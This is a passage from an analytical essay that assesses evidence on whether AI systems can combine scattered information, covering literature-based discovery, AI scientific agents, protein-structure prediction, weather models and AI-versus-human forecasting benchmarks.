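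The results above also lack scores for people working under the same conditions, so it is hard to use them as evidence that AI combines more than people can. At 238 words a minute, a person would take nearly seven hours to read 128,000 tokens and about 13 working weeks to read 10 million. Nobody could match GPT-5's speed at linking two facts across a million characters. However, an accountant with a spreadsheet and those 13 weeks would probably get more than 11 per cent of the questions about financial reports right.

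One of the counting tests includes work by people, but only as the answer key. Bertsch and colleagues took some of their questions from transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had already recorded the episodes' dice rolls and spells by hand and checked each other's figures. GPT-5 matched their records on 59 per cent of questions about one episode and 37 per cent of questions about three.

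## What AI has found by joining separate bodies of research

Whoever writes a test on long documents knows beforehand which facts belong together, but researchers don't. The most persuasive evidence for premise 3, the claim that AI systems can bring enough facts together, would therefore be an AI system finding true connections that people had missed. The model for this is Don Swanson's work on fish oil, although he reached the conclusion himself and used computers only to search for papers.

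### How Swanson linked fish oil to Raynaud's

In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Swanson relied on more than blood viscosity. His argument had four steps:

1. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was too viscous, that their platelets (the cell fragments that start clots) clumped too readily, and that their blood vessels constricted too easily.
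2. Papers on fish oil reported that it had the opposite effect on all three.
3. Literature searches turned up no article that connected the two subjects.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

Literature-based discovery means finding a new hypothesis by linking published results that no one had connected. In its simplest form, one set of papers shows that A affects B, another shows that B matters in disease C, and the researcher proposes A as a treatment for C.

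Such chains can easily mislead. The effect of A on B may be too small to matter, or B may be a result of the disease instead of a cause, so correcting it doesn't help the patient. Having three intermediate steps instead of one made Swanson's hypothesis safer, but by less than if the steps had been independent, since viscosity and clumping are related.

*Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reported a trial of the idea in 32 patients. Among those whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, cold water no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. This evidence is encouraging but comes from very few people, and patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

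Swanson used the same method in *Migraine and Magnesium* (1988) to find eleven neglected connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. He and Neil Smalheiser later built a program, Arrowsmith, that lists the words and phrases shared by the titles of two sets of papers. The user then reads the list and looks for a plausible mechanism connecting the two topics.

### Four tests for a discovery

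A case is good evidence that an AI system made a discovery by integrating information if it passes four tests:

1. The facts came from separate sources.
2. Nobody had linked them before.
3. Someone has verified the link.
4. The system drew the link, and not its user.

Novelty is the hardest of these to establish. In October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful to Bloom, but it had not produced new ones.

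The answer may also have been in a model's training data without anyone knowing, because companies rarely publish that data. When a user supplies three papers and asks how they are related, the user has already chosen which papers to connect, which in Swanson's case took his particular combination of reading. Swanson's own discovery passes every test except the last.

### Answering questions from the literature

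Much of the evidence about AI and scientific literature comes from systems that answer a researcher's question. In *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) compared PaperQA2, an agent from the non-profit FutureHouse, with biologists who could use the internet. The test had 248 multiple-choice questions, and each biologist answered some of them. PaperQA2 got 66 per cent right and the biologists about 68 per cent. Both could decline to answer, and on the questions they did answer, PaperQA2 was right 85 per cent of the time and the biologists 74 per cent.

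The word "superhuman" in the title depends on that last comparison. "Synthesis" is also a generous term, because each answer was a detail in the body of a single paper. Finding those details is demanding, but it is a poor test of whether a system can combine information from several papers.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. Skarlinski and colleagues had the agent check the claims in 93 biology papers against the rest of the literature. It reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70 per cent of those they reviewed. Finding a contradiction requires considering both claims together, so this is information integration, though of only two claims at a time. The task is also easier because it is obvious what to look for with each claim, namely anything that contradicts it.

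*Synthesizing Scientific Literature with Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScholar, a system that answers questions by drawing on several papers. It searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, reviews the draft and searches again for what is missing. Experts compared its answers with those written by other experts, and preferred OpenScholar's 51 per cent of the time when it ran on a small model and 70 per cent when it ran on GPT-4o. When GPT-4o ran without OpenScholar's search, experts preferred its answers only 32 per cent of the time, and 78 to 90 per cent of its citations were to papers that didn't exist.

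So the same underlying model lost to experts without a search system and beat them with one. But the experts liked OpenScholar's answers largely because they covered more, and a survey that covers nine of ten methods is still useful. Most of this work is aggregation, which saves researchers a great deal of reading but doesn't show that the system would notice something absent from every paper it read.

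### Systems that propose hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist attempts to join separate bodies of research. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Towards an AI Co-Scientist*, and then in *Nature* in 2026. A scientist gives the system a research goal. Some of its agents propose hypotheses from the literature, and others criticise them. The hypotheses then compete in pairs in a tournament, and the winners are revised further.

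Co-Scientist's best-known success concerns pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. The tail of such a particle normally fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet one family of this DNA turns up in many species. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered why in the laboratory but had not published the answer. The DNA makes its own protein shell and then takes tails from several different viruses, so it can enter several different species. In two days, Co-Scientist produced the same explanation and ranked it first among its hypotheses.

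The result is impressive, but the system had less left to work out than the early reports suggested. In 2023, Penadés's group had published a paper showing that this family of DNA takes tails from viruses, and the system had access to it. The system still had to work out that the tails could come from viruses of different species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the system had put them together. If so, the system integrated existing information to answer a question that an expert had chosen and described.

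Experts rated Co-Scientist's proposals for 11 research goals 3.6 out of 5 for novelty and 3.1 for impact. These ratings measure how promising the proposals look, and Gottweis and colleagues did not report what share of the system's claims were correct.

The agent system Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025) has a more useful record. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and writing about 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Its agents record their findings in a shared store, so they can search the literature to follow up a pattern in the data or run a new analysis to follow up a paper. In one run on data from ageing brains, Kosmos found that certain vulnerable neurons were making less of the proteins that keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. Other research had shown that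 immune cells eat cells that expose this fat. Together, these findings suggested why those neurons are lost.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from Kosmos's reports.

| Basis of the statement | Share judged accurate |
|---|---:|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two, or interpretation | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Kosmos was therefore least reliable at synthesis, the task that matters most here. The percentages imply that reviewers judged only 19 synthesis statements and accepted 11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. There is also reason to expect any system to score lower on synthesis, since a conclusion may require both a correct analysis and a correct reading of the literature. If errors in the two are independent, Kosmos would get both right only 70 per cent of the time (0.855 × 0.821).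 The remaining drop, from 70 to 58 per cent, would come from combining them badly.

Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three matched results that other researchers had reached in work that Kosmos did not read during its run, and Mitchener's team counts the other four as new. The team chose which discoveries to highlight, so the list is weak evidence of how often a run produces anything of value.

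### One toolkit, many fields

BootLoops, a set of programs for language models to operate, is a more deliberate attempt to join distant fields. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, built it using Anthropic's model Claude. In *BootLoops*, Schwartz (2026) argues that many scientific problems already have exact solutions in distant fields, but few people know both fields. He acknowledges that no single ingredient of the toolkit's methods is new. Anthropic funded the project, and AI wrote all the code apart from modified versions of public programs.

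The work began in particle physics, with integrals needed to predict what happens when particles collide. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* reports that Claude read the relevant papers and wrote software that solved 30 of the integrals, including 15 that nobody had solved before. The system then looked in other fields for problems with a similar mathematical structure.

One of these was Bayesian evidence, the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis, averaged over the possible values of whatever the hypothesis leaves open. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, and lands heads, heads, tails. If *k* of the first *n* tosses were heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is

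(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The chance of the first head is therefore 1/2, of the second head 2/3, and of the tail after two heads 1/4. Multiplying these gives the evidence, exactly 1/12, without integration or simulation.

Biologists comparing possible family trees of species face a much larger version of this problem. Their data are counts of patterns in DNA, and the evidence for each tree is an integral that they usually estimate by random sampling. These integrals have the same form as those in particle physics, with polynomials raised to various powers. Physicists had worked out rules, like the one for the coin, that connect whole families of such integrals, and BootLoops applies those rules to the trees. In a preprint with the evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards, according to UA.News, it showed that two possible trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have exactly the same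 probability. No amount of sampling could establish that, because estimates of two equal numbers nearly always differ slightly.

Biologists often want trees of hundreds of species, but Schwartz gives exact answers only for trees of four or five, under the simplest models of how DNA changes, and says that the computation needed rises steeply with more species.

#### Medicare's stars

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, gives health plans star ratings. For some measures, it sets the boundaries between ratings to make the scores within each group as close together as possible, measured by the sum of their squared distances from the group's average. The usual software improves the boundaries step by step and can stop before it finds the best ones.

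The statistician Walter Fisher published an exact method in 1958. Let *D*(*k*, *m*) be the smallest possible total for splitting the lowest *m* scores into *k* groups, and let *c*(*j* + 1, *m*) be the total for one group that runs from score *j* + 1 to score *m*. Then

*D*(*k*, *m*) = minⱼ [*D*(*k* − 1, *j*) + *c*(*j* + 1, *m*)]

In the best division into five groups, the first four groups must be the best four-group division of the scores below the last boundary. A program can therefore solve the smaller cases first and reuse the results. With 400 plans, there are about a billion ways to place four boundaries, but this method is guaranteed to find the best one with only about 320,000 comparisons.

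UA.News reports an estimate from the preprint that optimal boundaries could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion in 2025–2027. Plans with high ratings earn bonus payments, so the saving would come from plans that lose a star and from whatever their members would have received. The case is a modest example of integration. The useful step was to ask whether Medicare was using Fisher's method, which was not obscure. Haizhou Wang and Mingzhou Song had published a free program for it in 2011.

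#### Borrowed arithmetic

Another import is interval arithmetic, which carries a guaranteed margin of error through every step of a calculation. Schwartz illustrates the need for it with a sequence that starts with 2 and −4, after which each term depends on the two before it:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/*x*ₙ + 3000/(*x*ₙ*x*ₙ₋₁)

The hundredth term is almost exactly 6, but an ordinary computer program returns 100, with no warning, because its rounding error grows about seventeenfold at each step. Interval arithmetic either returns digits that are certain to be right or reports that it cannot guarantee any.

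Schwartz applies exact arithmetic to the US limit on ozone in outdoor air, 70 parts per billion. The rules discard digits at several stages of the calculation, so the last digit can determine whether a place near the limit complies. This mathematics is also decades old, and the contribution is to connect it with a regulation.

#### What the experts added

The project considered about 400 candidate problems. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the project produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. Even if each manuscript came from a different problem, fewer than one in ten of the problems has led to a manuscript so far.

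Not all 36 are cases of joining fields. A database of word stress in 6,072 languages and an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations are mainly aggregation. Many research assistants could check the data and code behind 4,452 economics papers if they were paid to do it. These uses of AI are valuable, but they are evidence about its speed and capacity for effort rather than its ability to join fields.

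In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped giving Claude the problems he wanted solved and let it look for ones that suited it. Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but of little scientific interest at first. Specialists checked the results and steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. NDTV Profit reports that one ecologist told him a finding would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped turn it into a better model.

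A connection can be true, new and properly calculated, and still not be worth publishing. This problem is separate from the false links that make searching every pair of findings so laborious. Nobody had to explain why the fish-oil hypothesis was interesting, because it concerned a treatment for a painful disorder.

Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends simply to agree with it in unfamiliar fields. This is a further problem because AI is most needed to connect fields that no single person knows, and users are least able to check those connections. In an earlier project within his own subject, described in *Vibe Physics*, Schwartz had already found Claude sloppy enough that judging its accuracy required expert knowledge.

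BootLoops addresses part of this problem by having programs calculate every number, so the AI model never supplies a digit from memory. When a search indicates that no solution exists, Schwartz recommends hiding a known solution of the same kind in the data to check that the program finds it, because a bug could make it skip part of the search. Such controls catch errors in calculation, but they can't detect that a model of a forest leaves out something every ecologist knows about.

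He nevertheless concludes that "A model that has read everything can bring everything together." His own project supports the narrower claim that Claude can recognise when two problems share an equation and then write the software to move a method from one to the other. This works only if Claude is given the problems in exact mathematical form, and neither the Raynaud's papers nor the fish-oil papers contained an equation that would have revealed the link.

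### Disputed discoveries

The table applies the four tests to the fish-oil case and five later ones.

| Case | Separate sources | New link | Verified | Drawn by the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish oil and Raynaud's | Yes | Yes | Partly, in a small trial | No |
| Bacterial DNA and virus tails | Mostly | Unpublished, but known to the team | Yes | Yes, on a question the team set |
| Medicare's star boundaries | Yes | Probably, for Medicare | The calculation is exact | Probably, with human guidance |
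| The 1808 sketchbook | Yes | Apparently | Largely, by a diary | In part |
| Anthropic's enzyme system | Unclear | Disputed | Unclear | Disputed |
| A 2026 proof of an Erdős problem | Reportedly | Apparently | A proof can be checked | Apparently |

For the 1808 sketchbook, GPT-6.2 Astra proposed the name and found the footnote, but the strongest evidence for the attribution came from Humphries, who compared the diary with the drawing of the fort himself. The model still helped by narrowing a hopeless search to a single set of papers.

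Anthropic's September 2026 claim that Claude helped to discover an enzyme system is harder to assess. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI Really Make a Scientific Discovery on Its Own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the enzymes may still be as remarkable as Anthropic says, but the case is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries by joining separate bodies of research, because Claude already had the group's findings. A log of everything Claude read before it reached its conclusion would do much to settle how far it relied on them.

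The Erdős proof is the strongest of the three examples because anyone with the training can check it. It reportedly borrows a formula from another area of mathematics, and recognising that the formula applies would count as joining separate bodies of research. But the proof also depends on two other abilities, and either might have been the main obstacle.

One possible explanation is reasoning power. After choosing the formula, the model still had to work through every step of the argument, and mathematicians may have considered the same formula but given up on the details. Another is effort. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem in one attempt, 300 independent attempts give it a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Few mathematicians would attempt a problem of minor interest 300 times, but a model can, and someone who reads only the successful attempt may mistake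 the result of many tries for a flash of insight.

Giving capable mathematicians the problem and the formula, but not the proof, could distinguish between these explanations. If they solve the problem in an afternoon, finding the connection was the hard part. If they remain stuck, the model's advantage lay in reasoning or persistence. The same experiment would work with a weaker model in place of the mathematicians, and would then be easy to repeat on many problems.

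Schwartz's earlier physics project achieved a large gain through effort alone, in a single field that he already knew well. He reports that it produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens.

### Fewer topics, more papers

The largest study of how AI affects the breadth of research found that work using AI covers a narrower range of subjects, although AI might be expected to widen that range if it makes distant fields easier to join. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods. They also represented every paper's subject as a point in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, so that they could measure how wide an area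 a set of papers covered.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than other research. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted work were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with each other. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where AI methods work best.

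This study is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it first appears. The papers go back to 1980, and most of the AI in them is machine learning that finds patterns in a dataset, not a language model that reads across disciplines. The 5 per cent shrinkage is also small, and ambitious scientists may have chosen both AI and popular topics for the same reasons. The study does undermine the assumption that giving people a tool with access to everything will lead them to explore every topic.

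Newer systems may have a similar tendency. The models that Shen and colleagues tested kept returning to the same few fields unless told to look for analogies. According to UA.News, BootLoops favours older papers that many others have already cited, so it may overlook some topics. Preferring well-known papers makes sense when looking for a reliable method, but it makes new connections like the fish oil one harder to find, because somebody has probably already connected a widely cited finding to something else.

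## Patterns across many variables and the limits of prediction

Some regularities, unlike the link between fish oil and Raynaud's, may be impossible to state in a sentence because they consist of hundreds or thousands of clues, each almost useless alone. Suppose a disease has 1,000 independent clues, and each points to the right diagnosis 52 per cent of the time. A doctor who follows one clue does barely better than chance, but a majority vote of all 1,000 is right about 90 per cent of the time. Nobody would learn such clues from experience, because it takes about 2,500 patients to distinguish a two-point edge from luck.

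Counting votes is only aggregation. A problem requires information integration when there are thousands of clues and the meaning of each depends on others, as with conditions A and B in the drug example.

Noah Smith suggests that some useful regularities may be too complex for a person to hold in mind. He calls them "cloud laws" in a 2026 essay for Noahpinion. His main example is language, and he suggests that economies, politics, plasma or turbulent air might follow such laws too. He expects AI to find them because it can process huge amounts of data together, even if it never becomes much cleverer than a person. He thinks groups of people couldn't do the same because they would have to simplify the pattern to explain it to each other.

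Language is a weaker precedent than it seems. People can already grasp its pattern, since every child learns to use the rules even though nobody can state them all. People have also written trillions of words for a model to learn from, whereas there are only about 200 national economies and nobody can rerun their histories. The shapes of proteins are a better precedent, because they follow a pattern that no person can use by eye and that researchers can check against an independent measurement.

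### Working out a protein's shape from its relatives

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Most proteins fold into a compact shape that largely determines what they do. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but reading the amino acid sequence is cheap. Databases contain thousands of related sequences for many proteins, because species inherited slightly different versions from a common ancestor.

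Suppose positions 10 and 60 touch in the folded protein, and one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that makes the positive one negative would push them apart and might ruin the protein. A second mutation that makes the other one positive would repair it. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a researcher who sees this in the sequences can guess that they touch.

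Neither position's history reveals this alone, so the inference requires integration across positions. Across sequences it is closer to aggregation.

Positions can also vary together without touching. If position 10 touches 60, and 60 touches 35, then 10 and 35 will be correlated too. Suppose each touching pair has a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between 10 and 35 will then be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is higher than the 0.5 that a genuine but weaker contact elsewhere might have. To remove the false link, researchers calculate how much correlation remains between positions 1 and 3 after allowing for position 2:

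(*r*₁₃ − *r*₁₂*r*₂₃) / √[(1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)]

In the example, the top line is 0.64 − 0.64, so nothing remains.

Direct coupling analysis, which Weigt, White and colleagues introduced in 2009, makes this correction for every position at once. It gives each possible sequence *a*₁, …, *a*_L a probability:

*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*_L) = (1/*Z*) exp[Σᵢ *h*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)]

The *h* terms describe which amino acids each position favours, the *J* terms describe which combinations each pair of positions favours, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Pairs with strong *J* terms probably touch. Enough predicted contacts determine the fold, much as a table of distances between cities determines a map. Marks, Colwell and colleagues used this approach on 15 proteins in *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation* (2011). Over most of each chain, their predictions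 were off by 2.7 to 4.8 ångströms (an atom is one or two ångströms across).

A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair needs 361 independent *J* values, making about 1.8 million in all. No person could estimate those by reading sequences, so a computer was essential for applying the principle that positions that touch tend to change together. But the principle itself is simple, and people thought of it without a computer.

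AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, is closer to what Smith has in mind, because it learned to predict proteins' shapes from their sequences by training on measured structures. Nobody can state everything its weights contain. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* that its median error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström in a blind contest in 2020, compared with 2.8 for the next best system.

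Its accuracy drops sharply with fewer than about 30 related sequences, while going beyond about 100 helps only slightly. Chance explains much of the difficulty with small families. Among 30 sequences, unrelated positions will often seem to vary together, and the largest accidental correlation among 4,950 pairs of positions would typically be around 0.6. A true correlation of 0.5 would be hard to tell from the accidental ones. With 1,000 independent sequences, the largest accidental correlation would be about 0.12, so the true one would stand out. Sequences from closely related species are nearly identical, so a thousand of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones.

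ESMFold, a later system from Meta, appears to share this limit, although it needs only one sequence as input. *Evolutionary-Scale Prediction of Atomic-Level Protein Structure with a Language Model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2023) describes how ESMFold builds on a language model trained on many millions of protein sequences. ESMFold does best on proteins whose sequences that model can predict well, which suggests that the model's weights now contain the information about related proteins. For a protein unlike anything in the databases, there may be no pattern to find.

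### Guessing the results of experiments

Researchers can check a predicted protein against a measured one. BrainBench tests whether language models have absorbed similarly diffuse patterns from the scientific literature, where the evidence is much messier. In *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the results, for example from an increase in some brain activity to a decrease. The task was to pick the real version.

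Language models averaged 81 per cent, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Counting only the people who reported the most expertise on each question raised the human score only to 66 per cent.

The models didn't have to explain their choices. Luo and colleagues measured how surprising each version was to the model, using a quantity called perplexity:

exp[−(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)]

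Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer. Many small differences in the probability of individual tokens can therefore add up to a judgement about an experiment.

When the researchers gave the models only the sentences with the results, accuracy fell sharply. The models had evidently been relating the results to the background and methods, not just choosing whichever finding sounded more normal. This is good evidence that they integrate information within an abstract, but weaker evidence that they can predict experiments, because scientists write the background after they know the results. An author who found that a drug impaired memory will introduce the subject differently from one who found that it helped, and the model may use that difference to pick the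 right result. Luo and colleagues found no signs that the models had memorised the abstracts, but that check can't rule out such clues.

A follow-up supports the idea that the models use different patterns from people. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), Luo, Ramscar and Love trained models on neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order. These models did about as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text, while no human reader could learn as well from reversed text as from normal text.

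A newer test, on AI research instead of neuroscience, gives fewer clues to the answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) described two competing research ideas and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past outcomes and connected to a paper search was right 77 per cent of the time. On a subset about language processing it scored 64 per cent, while human experts scored 49. Leading models without the extra training did no better than chance, even though their training data presumably included much of the same literature. On unpublished ideas, the trained system was right about 64 per cent of the time. That would be useful for deciding which experiments to run first, but it is far too low to replace them.

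### Why better measurements buy so little time

Some systems limit prediction however well anyone combines the data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to completely different outcomes. If the initial error is δ₀ and it grows at rate λ, the time until it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ is

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. The table shows how long a temperature forecast would stay useful if an error of 10 degrees made it worthless.

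| Error in the initial measurements | Days until the error reaches 10 degrees |
|---:|---:|
| 1 degree | 6.6 |
| 0.1 degrees | 13.3 |
| 0.01 degrees | 19.9 |
| 0.001 degrees | 26.6 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by the same 6.6 days, a pattern Heninger and Johnson describe as logarithmic returns. Averaging *n* independent measurements reduces the error only by a factor of √*n*, so it would take 100 times as many thermometers to gain less than a week, and 10,000 times as many to gain less than two.

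The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large storms. Better measurements remove the errors in large features first and leave the fast-growing ones. Suppose the first tenfold improvement extended the forecast by 6.6 days, the next by half as many, and so on. Even infinitely many improvements would extend it by only about 13 days in total.

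Chaotic systems can still have predictable statistics. Anyone with old records can estimate how often it rains in London in March, even though nobody can know whether it will rain there on a given day next March. Heninger and Johnson expect that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and they think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable.

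### What AI weather models have changed

Conventional weather forecasts simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about four decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the process using its own prediction. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (2023) that GraphCast's ten-day forecasts beat the leading conventional forecasts on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute to run.

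Its successor GenCast produces many possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead and beat the leading conventional system of that kind on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs those conventional systems, began issuing forecasts from its own AI model in February 2025. Google says WeatherNext 2, which it released that November, improves on its previous model for almost every variable in forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

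This success supports Smith's argument, because the models learned to forecast a system with millions of interacting variables without anyone giving them the equations. But people had already written down good equations for the atmosphere, so its regularities aren't beyond human understanding. Almost all of the improvement is within the first two weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random at about 15 days.

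One experiment seems to break that limit, but it relied on information that forecasters don't have. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to adjust GraphCast's initial conditions, and its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. The same adjustments helped a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its errors by 21 per cent at most, so they were partly correcting GraphCast's own faults.

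AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather can't simulate the effect. The tiny errors they introduced did not grow as fast as physics predicts. A model with that defect can't establish that the two-week limit is wrong, even if its forecasts are excellent several days ahead.

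### Irreducible error in human affairs

No known equations describe elections or wars, so nobody can calculate the limit on how accurately they can be predicted. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people are already close to it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), quoted in Noahpinion, argues that many important tasks have a high irreducible error, which is the error that remains even with the best possible use of the available information. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools.

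The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, makes the claim more precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the available information supports a probability *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If *q* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster still expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the second term is already small for the best human forecasters.

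A single surprise can't show whether a forecast was wrong. In November 2026, prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, gave the Republican Darline Graham a 70 per cent chance of winning a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost, as *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) reports. The markets' estimate of *q* may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the less likely outcome happened.

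The value of *q* also depends on what information is available. A campaign's unpublished polls might move it from 0.7 to 0.9, which would reduce the "irreducible" part of the score from 0.21 to 0.09. A machine that finds relevant facts others have overlooked could therefore do better than people who reason perfectly from the usual sources.

Daniel Reeves has some of the best evidence that there is little room to improve predictions. He and several colleagues compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models for American sports and film revenues, and the markets won by only a few per cent. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard to predict as next month's weather, and he expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years. But he thinks AI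 will far surpass people at most other things, and that forecasting is therefore a bad test of whether AI will transform the world.

Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. For instance, they cap salaries so that teams are evenly matched, and nobody does this for geopolitics. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the best forecasters improve on uninformed guesses by about three times as much as the markets did in Reeves's sports data.

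Alexander also estimates how much better an ideal forecaster might be. On a rough scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, professional forecasters get about 35 and the strongest human team perhaps 40 to 50. By comparing possible future gains with past ones, and with chess computers' lead over people, he gets ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. When a market is at 50 per cent for an event that will happen, forecasters at those levels would on average say 54, 56 and 62 per cent. Alexander admits that these calculations are rough, and he gives only a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best people. Still, one team already beats ordinary professionals, which is evidence that the professionals have not reached the limit.

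### AI against human forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024), an early systematic comparison of AI and human forecasters, tested language models only on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, so the models couldn't have seen the answers in training. The models of the time did worse than superforecasters, people with the best records in past forecasting competitions.

Metaculus runs the most up-to-date comparison. Its paid professionals, called Pros, and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's score relative to the Pros, where a negative number means the Pros did better.

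| Season | Bots' score relative to Pros |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap almost disappeared within a year. The summer result is a statistical tie, with a *p*-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be as large as 6 points in either direction. Four of the ten individual Pros still finished ahead of every bot.

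A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far below the team of the best ten, so how well the bots used their information mattered more than how many bots were averaged.

Bots did even better in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

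The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute calls this parity rather than victory, and notes that it last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024.

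Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates, although they normally discuss their forecasts and update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A model can score respectably by copying a price that already combines what thousands of traders know.

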